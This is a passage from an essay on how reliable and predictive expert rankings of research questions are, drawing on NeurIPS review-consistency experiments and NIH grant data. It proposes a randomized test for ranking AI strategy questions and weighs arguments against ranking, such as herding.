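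Reliability also depends on how much the items differ. Reviewers for one Norwegian funder disagreed the least of the four, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but their reliability was also the lowest because most applications received similar scores. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, seven earlier studies found reliabilities from 0 to 0.5 for averaged ratings, but several covered only the best applications, such as the top 18%. Reliability was higher in data on the full range of applications. Experts rating a shortlist of AI strategy questions will likewise look less reliable once screening has removed the weak questions, even if their judgement is as good as before.

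NeurIPS has twice tested whether two committees would accept the same papers. In 2021 the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees, which didn't know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The first experiment, in 2014, gave similar results with 166 papers.

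Agreement was worst at the top. The two committees in 2021 picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had picked at random, about one paper would have been on both. This is a good reason to publish broad tiers instead of a top ten.

Experts probably agree even less when rating research questions than when rating papers or grant proposals. A paper reports results and a proposal describes a method, but someone rating a bare question has to imagine both.

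Igor Rudan, who developed the CHNRI method of scoring health research, says in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that rankings in simulations stopped changing significantly once about 45 to 55 experts had scored the questions. The simulations drew on experts from the same exercises, so they show that opinion within one community stabilizes, but not that another community would agree. In AI strategy, people worried about extinction and people worried about jobs might produce different rankings, each of them very stable.

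### Do high scores predict better results?

Most studies of prediction compare reviewers' scores with later citations. The table combines results from Cortes and Lawrence with those in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), which also covers ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Both studies use the logarithm of citations so that a few heavily cited papers don't dominate the results.

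| Papers | Number | Correlation between score and citations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected but traced later | 680 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.15 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accepted | 2,285 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2023, accepted | 2,963 | 0.10 |

All of these correlations are weak, and the first could easily be zero. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with accepted papers' citations (0.25) than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

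Grant scores do little better. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 grants that review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had placed in the best 20% of applications. Within that group, scores predicted a grant's productivity poorly. An earlier analysis of the larger dataset of more than 130,000 grants had found a correlation, so the scores may distinguish good applications from mediocre ones but not show which of the good ones are better.

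Citations are a poor measure of whether AI strategy research improves decisions. They count attention from other researchers, and a confidential briefing that changed a minister's mind might never be cited. The results in the table therefore can't show whether experts can predict which strategy questions will improve decisions. But they make it hard to believe that a half-point gap in score between two good questions means much.

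### The bias from studying only the winners

The correlations are weak partly because of which work researchers were able to follow. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives the example of a selection test for American pilots. Across all applicants, test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was just as good for this group, but their scores were so similar that other differences between them mattered more.

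The same would happen to a ranking of research questions. Suppose scores correlate at 0.4 with how useful the answers turn out to be, and both follow bell curves. If people study only the top tenth of the list, the correlation among those questions will be about 0.18. With 20 finished studies, chance could easily make the observed correlation zero or negative, and the organiser might wrongly discard the ranking.

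Lindner and Nakamura looked at 39,337 applications to NIH. The agency funded 17% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had scores in the best 30%. The few low-scoring projects that received money weren't typical, because staff had picked them for some other merit and often negotiated changes before the work began. If those projects later did as well as the top-scoring ones, the scores could be useless, or staff could have chosen and improved the projects well.

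An AI institute could easily underestimate how well its ranking works. If it studies a low-ranked question only when an outstanding researcher insists on it, its low-ranked projects will look surprisingly good. It could also overestimate the ranking, because highly ranked questions tend to attract bigger budgets and would then do better even if the ranking were random.

This bias also complicates Cortes and Lawrence's claim that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The rejected papers made up three-quarters of all submissions, so their scores may simply have varied more. But for a funder who will only ever choose from a shortlist, a low correlation within the shortlist means that its exact order is of little use, whatever the reason for the low correlation.

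### Do rankings change what people study?

Health researchers have published more than 200 exercises based on CHNRI, but follow-ups are rare. In *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022) searched databases of papers and trials, as well as funders' websites, for work on the top 20 questions from a World Health Organization exercise. Over almost eight years, eight of the questions received a lot of suitable research, 11 received a moderate amount and one received little.

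This doesn't show that the ranking worked, because the search covered only the top 20 questions. Research on the questions ranked 50th to 70th may have grown just as fast. The experts may also have given high scores to topics that they and their colleagues already planned to study. Rudan himself says people need to compare the method's effects with what would have happened without it. A fairer follow-up would count studies on 20 high-ranked and 20 lower-ranked questions before and after the exercise, and compare the growth.

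Rankings seem to have the most influence when the people who make them also run the studies. A network of children's emergency doctors in the UK and Ireland published a list of priorities in 2015 and built its research programme around it. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* says that the network's studies have since addressed most of those priorities and helped to update national guidelines. An AI institute that ranks questions for its own staff is in a similar position, unlike a survey team that hopes outside funders will follow its list.

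Outside funders may have different preferences. At a 2009 meeting in Geneva, representatives of 16 funders each divided an imaginary $100 among the top ten priorities for each of five causes of child deaths. The average amount given to a priority ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, although all 50 priorities came from the top 5% of the ideas that experts proposed. *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* describes a review of 91 priority-setting exercises in poorer countries. Many of the exercises had no plan for turning the list into research projects. Even when a funder adopts a list, academics usually decide which proposals get funded. *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?*, a case study of tuberculosis, warns that academics may favour studies that fill gaps in knowledge over studies that help patients.

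Interviews can explain why some priorities get further than others. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 20 people who knew about 25 British exercises in which patients and doctors had chosen ten priorities together. Thirteen of the 20 had led an exercise. People who lead an exercise know a lot about how it worked, but they can't observe which studies would have happened without it.

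### What AI rankings have tested so far

The AI rankings described earlier are mainly evidence about agreement. The 2025 survey came out too soon after it closed to show whether its top areas yielded more than lower-ranked ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of conditional trees came closer to testing prediction by including two randomly chosen low-scoring questions. But the raters judged only how informative an answer would be, and nobody checked what studying the questions led to.

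In a few years, someone could test with little effort whether the stars that Barnett and Scher gave some questions in 2025 had any influence. They could take 50 starred questions and 50 unstarred ones, and count the studies and policy decisions that each group led to. Because the stars weren't assigned at random, a difference wouldn't prove that the stars caused it. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that the stars had much influence.

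### A test for AI strategy

A proper test of prediction needs some lower-ranked questions that nobody has hand-picked. It could work like this:

1. **Fix the ranking in advance.** The organiser deposits a dated copy of every score. For each question, forecasters also estimate the chance that a study of a stated size will change a named decision within two years, and the decision-maker writes down what she would do today.
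2. **Draw questions at random.** After removing any that would be dangerous to study or publish, the funder draws half the projects from the top tier and half from the rest of the list.
3. **Assign researchers by lot.** Each researcher names several questions from both groups that she could study, and a draw settles which one she gets. Otherwise the best researchers might all take top-ranked questions.
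4. **Treat the projects alike.** They get the same budget, the same time and the same amount of advice. Nobody tells the researchers how their questions ranked.
5. **Hide the ranks from the judges.** Two years after the projects end, at least three judges read a file on each one, including interviews with decision-makers and documents from before and after. They assess whether a decision changed, whether the study contributed to the change, and whether the evidence justified it.

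The last part of step 5 matters because a misleading study can also change a decision. The organiser should also report how often the judges agree, since they may be no more consistent than grant reviewers.

This test is difficult because it needs many projects. Suppose 30% of the top-ranked projects change a decision and 15% of the others do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the funder needs about 120 projects in each group. If each project takes one researcher a year, that is 240 researcher-years, more than the whole field has in a year. If 50% of the top-ranked projects changed a decision instead of 30%, 27 per group would be enough.

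Several funders could share the cost. Using six-week projects instead would reduce the total to about 30 researcher-years, but the results would apply only to questions that someone can usefully study in six weeks. A single funder could spend a tenth of its budget on randomly chosen questions every year and combine the results over time. If a random question is worth half as much as a top-ranked one, this would reduce the programme's value by about 5%.

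Recording forecasts is worthwhile even without the random draw. The director of the invented institute gives her study of question B only a 15% chance of success, so if it fails, she will learn almost nothing about whether she chose well. After 20 or 30 projects, she could check whether those she rated at 50% succeeded about half the time.

Testing whether the ranking influences funding decisions needs a separate experiment. A funder with many grant panels could give the ranking to a randomly chosen half of them and compare what the two halves fund.

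### The case against ranking

Even a ranking that passes these tests could do harm if everybody follows it. Suppose ten institutes have one researcher-year each, and ten questions have each received one researcher-year of work. One question is 20% more valuable than the others, and returns are logarithmic. If all ten institutes choose the best question, they gain 1.2 × log₂ 11 ≈ 4.2 units. If each takes a different question, they gain 9 + 1.2 = 10.2 units. Following a correct ranking without looking at what others are doing would therefore lose more than half of the possible gain.

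Herding also makes everyone repeat the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about conferences, suggesting that since committees will make errors, it may be better if they make different ones. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 now has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted. Researchers could submit their rejected papers elsewhere, and many of these soon appeared at other conferences and in journals. If all the funders in AI strategy used one list, a researcher with an unpopular question would have nowhere else to apply.

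A partial lottery reduces both problems. *Research Funding*, which draws on the same reanalysis of NIH grants as Fang and colleagues, argues for having reviewers remove weak proposals and then drawing lots among the rest. A funder of research questions could check who already works on what, then draw lots within each tier. The evidence supports this for questions of similar quality, where scores predict little, but not for the whole list, because nobody has shown that experts can't recognise a bad question. Lotteries that sometimes included questions from a lower tier would also supply the randomly chosen projects needed for a test of prediction.

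Ranking probably favours questions with measurable answers. A question about chip exports comes with a decision, a date and a number, while a question about what it would mean for AI systems to share power with people has none. Giving conceptual work its own budget and ranking protects it from that comparison. Conceptual work may also need its own test, because judges who check after two years whether decisions changed would share the ranking's bias. They could instead ask whether other researchers rely on the new concepts.

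Some evidence supports the objection about personal fit. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used data from another machine-learning conference, ICML, where authors had ranked their own submissions in 2023. The papers that authors ranked first received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice, and the authors' rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Authors may promote their favourite papers more, and they were ranking finished work, so this doesn't prove that researchers can pick the best question in advance. Authors also overestimate their chances of acceptance. At NeurIPS in 2021, they typically gave their papers a 70% chance, but about 26% got in.

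These results suggest trusting researchers' judgment of which of their own ideas is best, but not of how good it is. An institute could let each researcher choose from the top tier of questions and spend one day a week on anything she likes. The free day also makes the institute somewhat less likely to miss discoveries that nobody was looking for. If the institute records what comes out of those days, it can later compare the results with those of the ranked projects and adjust the amount of free time.

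Finally, a single ranking hides raters' disagreements about the world. Publishing separate rankings from raters who expect catastrophe from AI and raters who don't would show where the two groups differ. A funder could start with questions in the top tier of both rankings, then divide the remaining money according to how likely it thinks each group is to be right. With more than three or four groups, each ranking would have too few raters to be reliable.
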